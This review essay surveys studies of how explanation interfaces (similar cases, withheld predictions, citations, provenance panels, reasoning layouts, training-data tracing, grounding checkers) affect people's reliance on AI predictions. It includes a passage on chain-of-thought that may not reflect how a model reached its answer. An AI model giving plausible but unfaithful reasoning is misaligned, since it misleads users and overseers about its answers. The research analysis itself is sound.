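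The result looked best among physicians who reported low confidence. They were right about 30% of the time with reference images, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. These subgroups are small, and physicians reported their confidence after seeing the screen, so the screen itself could have influenced who reported low confidence.

All four reference images show the predicted disease, so a physician can't tell from them whether another diagnosis would fit better.

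### Giving evidence without a recommendation

A system can show cases for every possible answer and leave out the prediction. In 2023, Miller proposed a general version of this, called "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering but doesn't recommend one. Users then have no recommendation to accept, although the system still influences them through the evidence it selects.

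Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, in *Never tell me the odds*, tested a version based on similar cases, which they call "pro-hoc" explanation because it takes the place of advice. Sixteen orthopedists judged whether each of 18 spinal X-rays showed a fracture. After each answer, the system showed the two most similar X-rays with the label the orthopedist had chosen and the most similar one with the opposite label. The orthopedist could then change the answer.

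The orthopedists' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance. They changed only 16 of their 288 answers, correcting 11 of the 61 wrong ones (18%) and making 5 of the 227 right ones wrong (2%). By this measure, they were quite good at choosing which answers to change. Some of this may come from taking a second look at X-rays they had found difficult, since no one reconsidered an answer without seeing similar cases.

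In Hou and colleagues' study, clinicians did receive a recommendation. They corrected about 25% of their wrong answers but gave up 11% of their right ones. The two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the figures illustrate a likely tradeoff, in which people who get no recommendation keep more of their right answers but get less help with their wrong ones. When a model is much more accurate than its users, withholding its answer could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

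Showing people similar cases can mislead them even when the system makes no recommendation. Cabitza and colleagues describe a fracture that was hard to see on an X-ray, for which the most similar X-rays showed no fracture. An orthopedist who had spotted the fracture might have dismissed it after seeing them. The display also favored the user's own opinion, showing two cases that supported it and only one that opposed it. When users' confidence in an answer changed, it rose about two thirds of the time, often without any change in the answer.

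The six less experienced doctors found the similar cases more useful than the ten specialists did, but none of the six improved, while six of the specialists improved. Sixteen people are too few to establish such a difference. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that confirming an overall improvement as small as the one they observed would take about 6,000 decisions.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

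A system could mislead people less often by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. They usually test it by calculation, assuming that when the system withholds a prediction, people decide as they would have without any AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician reviewed nine patients with severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient could have any combination of these. Every clinician reviewed three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions.

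The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one. They compared each group with the cases done without AI but don't report a test of the two groups against each other, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is uncertain.

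Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, the study required each clinician to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction could mean the condition was present or absent. Clinicians may also have given less thought to the missing condition because the ones still on the screen came to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people how to interpret a withheld prediction, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

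The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones for realism. A real system would have to rely on something like a low probability or a large distance from past cases, and would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

### Studying neighbors before starting work

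People could also learn where a model fails before they have to judge its predictions. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for therapists who assess how well people move after a stroke. The system adapts the Embedding Comparator to show the recordings most similar to a given one, whether the AI assessed them correctly, and how much therapists agreed about them. A therapist who sees that the AI often fails on patients who lean to one side can be more careful with the next such patient.

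Sixteen therapists used the AI both with and without this introduction. In both conditions they saw which features of the movement had influenced each prediction, and half of the AI's assessments were wrong. The table shows how their F1 score changed when they saw the AI's output. This score combines the share of true cases they found with the share of their flagged cases that were true.

| Condition | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
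|---|---|---|
| Feature explanations only | +4 | −11 |
| Neighbors beforehand, then feature explanations | +1 | −7 |

After the therapists studied neighbors, wrong AI assessments hurt their decisions less, but right ones also helped less. They may have learned which assessments to doubt, or they may just have followed the AI less. They agreed with a wrong output in 4.9% of their decisions with neighbors and 5.6% without, a difference of only one or two decisions. According to the paper's discussion, neighbors raised the share of right decisions by 2.7 points, but its table shows a rise of 0.7 points.

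After the introduction, the therapists averaged 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a practical advantage over remedies that slow down every decision, although the comparison would also have to include the time spent studying neighbors.

### Does a more interactive screen protect people?

Letting people question a model is one possible way to get them to check its predictions. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) compared two screens for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The explanatory screen gave a fixed summary of the important factors with a clinical interpretation, while the exploratory screen let users investigate the model interactively in several ways.

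Only 17 clinicians took part, and each saw just one wrong prediction per screen. Their accuracy after seeing the AI's output was 72.5% with the explanatory screen and 74.5% with the exploratory one, but the true difference could plausibly be more than 15 points in either direction. With both screens, the clinicians moved toward the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

With the explanatory screen, 11 of the 17 clinicians (65%) were appropriately skeptical of the wrong prediction, compared with 8 (47%) with the exploratory screen. The difference came from the ten clinicians with less experience of intensive care, five of whom were appropriately skeptical with the explanatory screen and two with the exploratory one. Six of the seven more experienced clinicians resisted the wrong prediction on both screens. With the exploratory screen, clinicians also became more confident after seeing the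 AI's output, without a matching gain in accuracy.

These numbers are too small to show which screen is safer. They are consistent with the effort account, since the exploratory screen took longer to use and demanded more mental effort, and with the heartbeat study, in which the students mostly did not use the editor's testing features. The clinicians suggested combining the two screens, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend starting with the simple summary and letting people open the interactive features when they want them.

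### What friction costs

Most of these remedies make it harder to accept a prediction without thinking, which designers call friction. But friction takes time, which matters to a physician with a full waiting room, and users may dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think*, people tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, and a hospital may struggle to keep staff using a tool that irritates them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* adds that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

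Friction can also make people reject correct predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 900 are right. If an extra step lowers acceptance of both correct and wrong predictions by 10 percentage points, people accept 10 fewer wrong predictions and reject 90 more correct ones. Even ignoring the time it takes, the step is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong prediction does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

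Requiring an extra step before acceptance only for doubtful predictions would take a reliable warning sign, and the most dangerous errors come without one. Designers could instead make predictions easier to check. In the maze studies, easier checking reduced overreliance without forcing people to check. For heartbeats, showing the closest beats from each likely class side by side might have the same effect.

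## Can answers from language models be judged in the same way?

An interface can show the closest heartbeats from each likely class because the heartbeat model has only four classes and its designers have plenty of labeled beats to search. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its answer is free text rather than one of a few labels, so an interface can't count which label is most common among similar past cases. Users also rarely have access to the training text, and web pages don't come labeled as true or false.

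The predicted probability is also less useful. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, but this measures how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is correct. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each of them improbable.

An answer may also contain many claims. If a chatbot makes ten claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Users therefore need to judge individual claims, reasoning steps or citations rather than accept or reject the whole answer. Designers have tried several ways to help them.

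| What the interface adds | What a user can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Whether they support the claim | Whether the documents are right |
| The data operations behind a number | How the program calculated it | Whether the data and the calculation suit the question |
| Reasoning steps laid out separately | Which step is wrong | Whether those steps produced the answer |
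| A second run with part of the input removed | Whether the answer depends on that part | Whether it should |
| Matching passages from the training data | Where the same wording occurs | Whether it is true, and whether it influenced the answer |
| An automated check | Whether another program finds support for the claim | Whether that program is right |

### Checking a claim against documents

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each review a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The screen showed the claim, the verdict ("true" or "false"), the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open without leaving the page. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Limiting the verdict to two words made probabilities useful again, because the researchers could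 calculate the certainty from the model's probabilities for "true" and "false".

One group saw no further explanation, a second read the model's reasons for its verdict, and a third read about what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Explanation | Used, of correct verdicts | Used, of wrong verdicts | Sensitivity $d'$ |
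|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. People in all three groups could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but about a third of the verdicts they used were wrong.

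Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name several things. They named the documents in 67.8% of decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1% and the certainty in 31.0%. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

People evidently valued the documents, but the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions, because every group had them. Choosing "do more research" also doesn't mean that someone spotted an error, just as choosing "not sure" didn't in the heartbeat study.

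In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether the claim itself was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A person who has two short, relevant documents may not need the AI's verdict, so the AI may help mainly by finding the documents.

The certainty figure was less helpful. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was no more common among correct verdicts than among wrong ones. Participants couldn't know this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

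The documents came without the names of their sources, though the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Statistics are a poor guide to reliability because unreliable sources can include them too.

Chatbots often give links instead of showing the documents. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. But according to Warren and colleagues, participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the experimenters had checked the sources' quality beforehand. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing a reputable name beside the answer.

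Citations can also mislead people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people put their own questions to a chatbot and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased their trust even when the experimenters had picked them at random from other people's questions. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already distrusted the answer may have been more likely to check.

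### Retracing a number

Published documents can't confirm a claim about a user's own data. Suppose a shop manager gives a chatbot the shop's website visit records, and it reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out. Many chatbots will show the code that produced such a number, but the manager may not be able to read it.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyzes data with a fixed set of operations and stores each operation and its result in a table. When the language model writes its answer, it attaches a reference to the relevant table entries to each number. If the manager points at "31.3%", a panel shows these steps:

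1. Keep only the visits from mobile devices.
2. Keep only those from South Africa.
3. Calculate the share that reached each stage: 67.3% put something in the cart, and 36% started to check out.
4. Subtract 36 from 67.3.

The panel also makes clear that the 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile visitors, including those who never put anything in the cart. Of those who did, about 47% (31.3 divided by 67.3) left before checking out. A manager who took the 31.3% in the sentence as a share of this smaller group would have greatly underestimated the problem.

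Ordinary code does the calculations, so the arithmetic should be reliable. But the language model selects which operations to run and which entries to cite, and it can select the wrong ones. If it omits the filter by country, the panel will show a correct calculation for the wrong visitors, and the manager has to notice that a step is missing.

Law and colleagues tested the panel in two experiments, each with 90 people who rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the first, every statement was correct, and the average rating was 2.55 with the panel, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. In the second, four of the ten were wrong.

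| Screen | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panel with the steps | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The comparison strongly favored the panel over the code, but it wasn't fair because the panel screen already showed each wrong number and the step that contradicted it in red. The result therefore shows that people believe an accurate warning, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have found the error by retracing the steps.

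The code screen had no such warnings, so it is better evidence that retracing helps. People rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower with code than without it, even though 16 of the 30 who saw code were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The average rating with code was still in the middle of the scale, so people doubted the wrong statements but did not reject them. A fairer test of the panel would leave out the red marks. It would also ask people to make a decision, since Law and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how accurate the statements seemed.

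### Finding the wrong step

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can be long, and one wrong step in the middle is easy to miss. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of displaying it:

- Plain text gave the whole solution at once.
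- Stepwise text showed one step at a time.
- The program-like layout turned each step into a line of simplified code.
- The graph showed quantities as boxes and the operations between them as links.

The last three also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own color. The 125 participants, all undergraduates, each used one layout to check ten solutions to school-level math problems. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and, if it was incorrect, identified the wrong step.

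| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive layouts were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly, so the graph's lead may be due to chance. No pair of layouts differed significantly in time either. The graph saved about 7 seconds on average, while times within each group had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds. The paper also reports an identical overall test statistic for both accuracy measures and for time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the evidence for the layouts comes from the pairwise tests.

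The first column has a more serious problem. Nine of the ten solutions that each participant saw contained an error, so someone who marked every solution "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average score with any layout. A layout could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious. Separate results for the correct solutions would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

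The figures for locating the error are more convincing, because people can't tell which step is wrong just by being suspicious. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. People located the error 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with plain text, which suggests that the graph helped them find errors.

The interactive layouts changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which feature helped. Color may also have a drawback. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the facts that support its answer. The highlights increased people's confidence in the model's answers, including wrong ones.

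The undergraduates could do school arithmetic, so once a layout drew their attention to a step, they could check it. A layout would help less with a step such as "this shadow suggests fluid in the lung". A graph can show that the conclusion depends on this step, but the reader still needs to know how to interpret the shadow.

### Does the written reasoning show where the answer came from?

Even if every step looks right, the steps may not be how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how well it reflects the process behind the model's output). A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence in the answer.

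This can happen because a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the calculations inside the network. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it, but steps written before the answer can influence it because the model processes them along with the question. The answer also depends on the rest of the input and on what the model learned in training, and the steps may omit what mattered most.

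One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a model labels this claim "false" mainly because most claims written in this style in its training data were false. It could still give three sensible reasons based on the documents. A reader who checked them would find nothing wrong, and so wouldn't learn how the model might fail on a true claim written in the same style.

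How much this matters depends on the type of reasoning. In arithmetic, if the starting facts are right and each step follows from the previous ones, the answer is right regardless of how the model arrived at it. A reader can therefore verify the answer by checking the starting facts and each step.

Medical reasons rarely settle a question in this way. A model might support a diagnosis of pneumonia with a patient's fever, cough and raised white cell count, and all three could be true. But if the record also mentions a swollen leg, which can point to a blood clot, the diagnosis may be wrong. A physician who checks only the stated reasons would confirm all three and become more confident in the diagnosis. To find the problem, she has to search the record for what the explanation left out.

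Another option is to test what the answer depends on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which chooses tests and diagnoses for emergency patients without writing any reasons. At each stage, it gives a probability to every available option. One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal. The system gave pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, a probability of 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan, so a reviewer can see which result changed the assessment.

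The reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again. When the researchers removed two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, the system's accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, but removing the imaging reports made no difference. Repeating a case is practical because a run takes about 2 seconds, compared with more than 90 for similar systems that write text. Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of 546 admissions, while the text-writing systems ranged from 86.1% to 91.7%.

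This restores two features of the heartbeat interface: probabilities for a fixed set of options and an input that the user can change. It is possible because the designers listed the options in advance, which they can't do for open questions. Like editing a heartbeat, it shows what a decision depends on but not whether the decision is right. Bao and colleagues traced four confident mistakes to a single imaging report each, but they already knew that those diagnoses were wrong, whereas a physician with a new patient wouldn't.

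### Tracing wording to the training data

For the few language models whose training data are public, an interface can search them for text that matches an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length:

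1. Find every passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. Passages can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the program drops any that lie inside a longer match.
2. Multiply together how common each token in a passage is, $p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_n)$. Long passages with rare words get the lowest values.
3. Keep the passages with the lowest values, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 450 tokens keeps at most 23.
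4. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, and merge any that overlap.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and the whole answer, then highlight the passages with the best matches most strongly.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so the program needs only about 40 to find where the passage belongs among trillions of tokens.

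In one example, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the passage and shows documents that contain it, often with a link to the original web page. If that page is reliable, the user has a reason to believe the claim.

The highlighting doesn't show whether a statement is true. A false statement that many websites repeat would get the same highlighting as a true one. A false statement that appears only in articles debunking it might too, because they quote it. A true statement in new wording might get none. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as evidence for the answer or as its cause.

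The documents that *OLMoTrace* finds resemble the similar cases in the heartbeat interface, but experts have not labeled them, and counting the pages that contain a sentence measures only how common the sentence is. *OLMoTrace* also compares words rather than the model's embeddings, so it would find the same matches if a person had written the answer.

Word-for-word matching can also miss the source of copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so longer pieces of code match only in short fragments that also occur in many other files. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

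The matches may also be in parts of the answer that matter less to the user. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The tool therefore had very few matches to show for the decision, which is the part that a user would accept or reject. The small share doesn't mean that the decision owed little to the training data, because a decision may be only a word or two long.

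Finding which training examples caused a model to state a fact is a different problem, which *TRAK* (2023) calls fact tracing. Influence functions are one approach, but Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

### When a program does the checking

Few people have time to open every source, so some designers have a second program check them. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that check an AI's statements about a patient's chest X-ray. A statement is grounded if it agrees with the radiologist's report and is supported by the reference text it cites.

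An AI's statement about a patient has to fit both the patient's report and the source it cites, so checking only the citation isn't enough. Suppose the AI writes that a patient's heart isn't enlarged and cites a suitable sentence from a medical reference site. The statement is grounded if the report describes a heart of normal size, but wrong if it describes an enlarged one.

The usual tests of such checkers don't reveal this weakness, because they remove or replace the citation but leave the report unchanged. A checker that doesn't use the report can therefore pass them. In a standard test, a simple word-matching program that was not given the report had a 96.6% chance of scoring a random grounded statement above a random ungrounded one, which was better than any general-purpose language model the researchers tried.

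They therefore trained checkers on pairs of examples with the same statement and citation but different reports. They set every checker to accept 90% of grounded test examples, then tried it on AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Checkers trained with these pairs accepted 23.9% of such statements on average, while those trained without contradicted examples accepted 83.0%, although they had passed the usual tests.

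To see what this would mean for a physician, suppose an AI writes 1,000 statements. The report contradicts 100 of them, the other 900 are grounded, and the checkers accept 90% of those 900.

| Checker | Accepts, of 900 grounded statements | Accepts, of 100 contradicted statements | Contradicted statements among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Trained without contradicted examples | 810 | 83 | 9.3% |
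| Trained with contradicted examples | 810 | 24 | 2.9% |

The physician learns almost nothing from the weaker checker's approval. The better checker's approval is useful, but 90 of its 166 warnings would be about grounded statements. If most warnings are false alarms, she may start to ignore them.

General-purpose language models without special training had the opposite weakness: they mostly checked statements against the report and neglected the citation. They accepted 83.0% of statements that agreed with the report but had a citation that didn't support them, while the specially trained checkers accepted 16.9%. So before relying on a green check mark, a user needs to know whether the checker compared the statement with the report, the citation or both.

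Even a perfect checker of this kind would test only whether a statement matches the report and the citation. If the radiologist missed a fracture, the checker could approve an AI statement that there is no fracture and reject one that correctly identifies it. The specially trained checkers were also worst at using the report when the finding was a fracture. When shown two examples that differed only in the report, they scored the grounded one higher between 56% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

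A checker's verdict is also a prediction about a single case, so the user has to decide whether to accept it. Law and colleagues found that people believed red marks on wrong numbers, but those marks were always right. Experimenters could put warnings on some correct claims and leave them off some wrong ones, then measure how often people follow the checker when it is right and when it is wrong.

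## What principles should guide the design of such an interface?

A warning beside a claim helps readers only if they can understand the warning and investigate it. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* starts from two gaps that can prevent this, both described by Hutchins and colleagues in their theory of interfaces. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what a display shows and how the user thinks about the subject. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the user wants to try and what the controls allow.

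A physician thinks about a heartbeat in terms of waves and intervals. A heat map marks a stretch of the trace but doesn't show what about it mattered, so she has to guess. This is a gulf of evaluation. An editor that changed one measurement at a time would create a gulf of execution. If she wanted to stretch a QRS complex that lasts a tenth of a second, she would have to work out new values for a dozen or more measurements.

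Closing these gulfs makes evidence easier to use but doesn't improve it. In the dermatology experiment, lay people could easily follow the written reasons, and those reasons did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Designers therefore also need principles for choosing which evidence to show.

### The four goals

Suresh and colleagues had four design goals. The first was to build the display from real examples, because people often solve new problems by recalling old ones, and physicians are far more familiar with heartbeats than with feature weights.

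The second goal is to make examples easy to compare. People tend to explain a case by what sets it apart from similar cases. Suresh takes three ways of showing these differences from research on visual comparison: placing items side by side, overlaying them, and marking the differences directly. Overlaying works for heartbeats, but overlaid sketches would be hard to read, so her QuickDraw prototype places the drawings side by side.

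The third goal is to show how the prediction is distributed over the classes, because a single label can make the prediction look more certain than it is. To do this, the heartbeat interface shows both the count of neighbors' labels and the individual beats behind the count.

The fourth principle is to let users probe the model in the terms of their own field. Each edit to the input should make sense for that kind of data, matter for the task, and be one that users would think of themselves. Inverting the colors of a photograph is a poor edit because it doesn't happen naturally, and so is changing single pixels, since no one looks at a photograph that way.

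Suresh and colleagues connect this last goal to "contestability", which they define as making questioning a system a normal part of using it. Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, use the word more strictly, for an interface that can take in a user's disagreement and resolve it. They surveyed 42 interfaces suitable for medical diagnosis, chosen from 1,539 search results, and found none that did this. The heartbeat editor wouldn't qualify either, because a physician can use it to find a reason to doubt a label but can't record her objection in it.

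### How well supported is each principle?

The table adds six principles from later experiments or from problems in the heartbeat study. "Tested" means an experiment varied the feature and measured its effect on people's decisions about predictions. "Partly tested" means other things changed too, or the experiment covered only part of the principle.

| Principle | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
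| Use real examples | Partly tested | Physicians accepted fewer wrong labels in the heartbeat study, but on different beats; similar images brought no clear gain in dermatology |
| Make comparison easy | Partly tested | Matching image patches helped people reject wrong labels (Taesiri and colleagues), but the classifiers differed too |
| Show the distribution over classes | Partly tested | Clinicians did better with a list of probabilities than with similar images (Tschandl and colleagues) |
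| Let users probe the model | Tested, no clear gain | Heartbeat study; Liu, Lai and Tan |
| Include rival classes | Tested, on birds | Acceptance fell more for wrong labels than for correct ones (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues) |
| Choose neighbors that look similar to people | Partly tested | People classified images better, but didn't see predictions (Liu, Tian and colleagues) |
| Let users answer first | Tested, mixed results | Interruptions of this kind reduced acceptance of wrong and correct predictions (*To Trust or to Think*) |
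| Fit the display to expertise | Partly tested | Lay people and physicians differed in dermatology, but the experiment didn't match screens to people |
| State which groups the training data cover thinly | Only argued | Suresh and colleagues |
| Show how far away the neighbors are | Only argued | Methods exist, but the heartbeat designers left distance out |

Showing users rival classes is the best-supported principle, and Cálem and colleagues also recommend it. They want to let users explore cases from other classes, because someone who sees only cases that fit a diagnosis may judge it by resemblance alone.

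The interface should show when the model had few training examples of the predicted class, even without an experiment to support this, because it takes only one line of text and no one in the heartbeat study thought of the issue unprompted. Suresh and colleagues cite a proposal by Cai and colleagues for an "AI primer", an introduction that covers behavior users may find surprising. A physician could easily forget a primer by the time she sees a fusion beat, so the interface could also show "about 650 of 81,123 training beats" next to the label. Class counts alone would still make this dataset look more varied than it is, since all those beats came from 47 people.

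### What clinicians do with these tools in practice

Fitting a display to a user's expertise is difficult. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses. The participants valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and two raised experience as a factor. One senior nurse said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

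Junior clinicians may also be the least likely to question what they see. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system, while junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it mainly to structure their own analysis. In the heartbeat study, two of the three students checked whether small edits changed the prediction, but none used the editor to test an idea about how the model worked.

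The people who most need to see rival cases may never see them if the cases appear only after a click. This is a reason to show the most important evidence by default. The editor can stay behind a click because it suits people who already have an idea to test.

Designers may need to show users a working prototype to learn what they need, because asking them isn't always enough. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months with a Norwegian team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team first tried to explain the patterns the model had found, but this didn't satisfy clinicians. It then built a working application and showed three clinicians its predictions for nine infants. After each infant, the clinicians gave feedback and the team decided what to build next. A simple graph of the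 prediction worked well because clinicians could use it to check the prediction against their own assessment.

Sporsem and colleagues call this kind of need an "evaluative requirement" and argue that prototypes and observation are the best way to find it. Their study supports this as design advice but provides little evidence about catching errors. One in ten infants in the screening program has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would include about one with the condition, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment.

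### A worked example: moderating short posts

Suresh also sketched versions of the interface for Twitter posts and photographs, but tested only the heartbeat version with users. The following design builds on the Twitter sketch and uses an invented forum, posts and numbers.

A model classifies forum posts as allowed, spam, harassment or threat. It was trained on 60,000 posts that moderators had labeled, 54,000 of them as allowed and only 300 as threats. It labels the new post "You're dead meat on Saturday, bring a mop" as a threat. A moderator has to decide whether to remove the post, leave it up, or refer it to a colleague.

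The program finds the 50 training posts with the closest embeddings. Of these, 26 are threats, 20 are allowed and 4 are harassment. The screen shows these counts, with "300 of 60,000 training posts" beside "threat". Below the counts, it shows the closest post from each class, even if that post isn't among the 50.

| Label | Closest post with that label |
|---|---|
| Threat | You're dead on Friday, I know where you park |
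| Allowed | You're toast on Saturday lads, 5–0 |
| Harassment | You're dead weight and everyone on here knows it |
| Spam | Dead cheap meat boxes, order by Saturday |

The moderator can see at once that the spam post is irrelevant. Comparing the first two posts is more useful. One mentions where the victim parks and the other mentions a score, so she opens the thread to check whether the post she is reviewing is about a match. If the moderators who labeled the training posts could also read the threads, the screen should include that fact, because two posts with nearly the same words may then have different labels for good reasons.

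Text needs its own methods of comparison, because overlaid sentences are unreadable. Suresh and colleagues suggest showing texts separately and highlighting differences in wording. Here the program could highlight "I know where you park" and "lads, 5–0". They also mention two tools for larger groups of texts. WordTree draws sentences as a tree that shows the wording they share and where they diverge. Tempura replaces specific words with general categories, so that "You're toast on Saturday" and "You're dead on Friday" might both fall under "You're [word] on [day]". A moderator with a queue to clear probably needs only the highlighting. She should also know that the highlighted differences may not be what the model responded to.

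The Twitter sketch includes edits that replace words, rephrase the text or insert random words. For this post, they might look like this:

| Edit | New text | What the moderator might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a phrase with a synonym | You're toast on Saturday, bring a mop | Same class |
| Replace a phrase with its opposite | You're safe on Saturday, bring a mop | Allowed |
| Replace a word with a hashtag | You're dead meat on #derbyday, bring a mop | More allowed neighbors |
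| Rephrase the whole post | On Saturday you're finished, so bring a mop | Same class |
| Insert a random word | You're dead meat on Saturday then, bring a mop | Same class |

The program can find replacement words in a thesaurus or through word embeddings, and it can rephrase a post by translating it into another language and back. All these methods can produce errors. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so word embeddings may offer "alive" as a substitute for "dead", and translation may turn "dead meat" into a phrase about food. The moderator should therefore review and approve the new text before the model runs, and she should also be able to type her own.

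A forum might add an edit to those in the sketch that swaps the name of one social group for another. If a harmless post is labeled "harassment" only when it mentions a particular group, the moderator has good reason to doubt the label.

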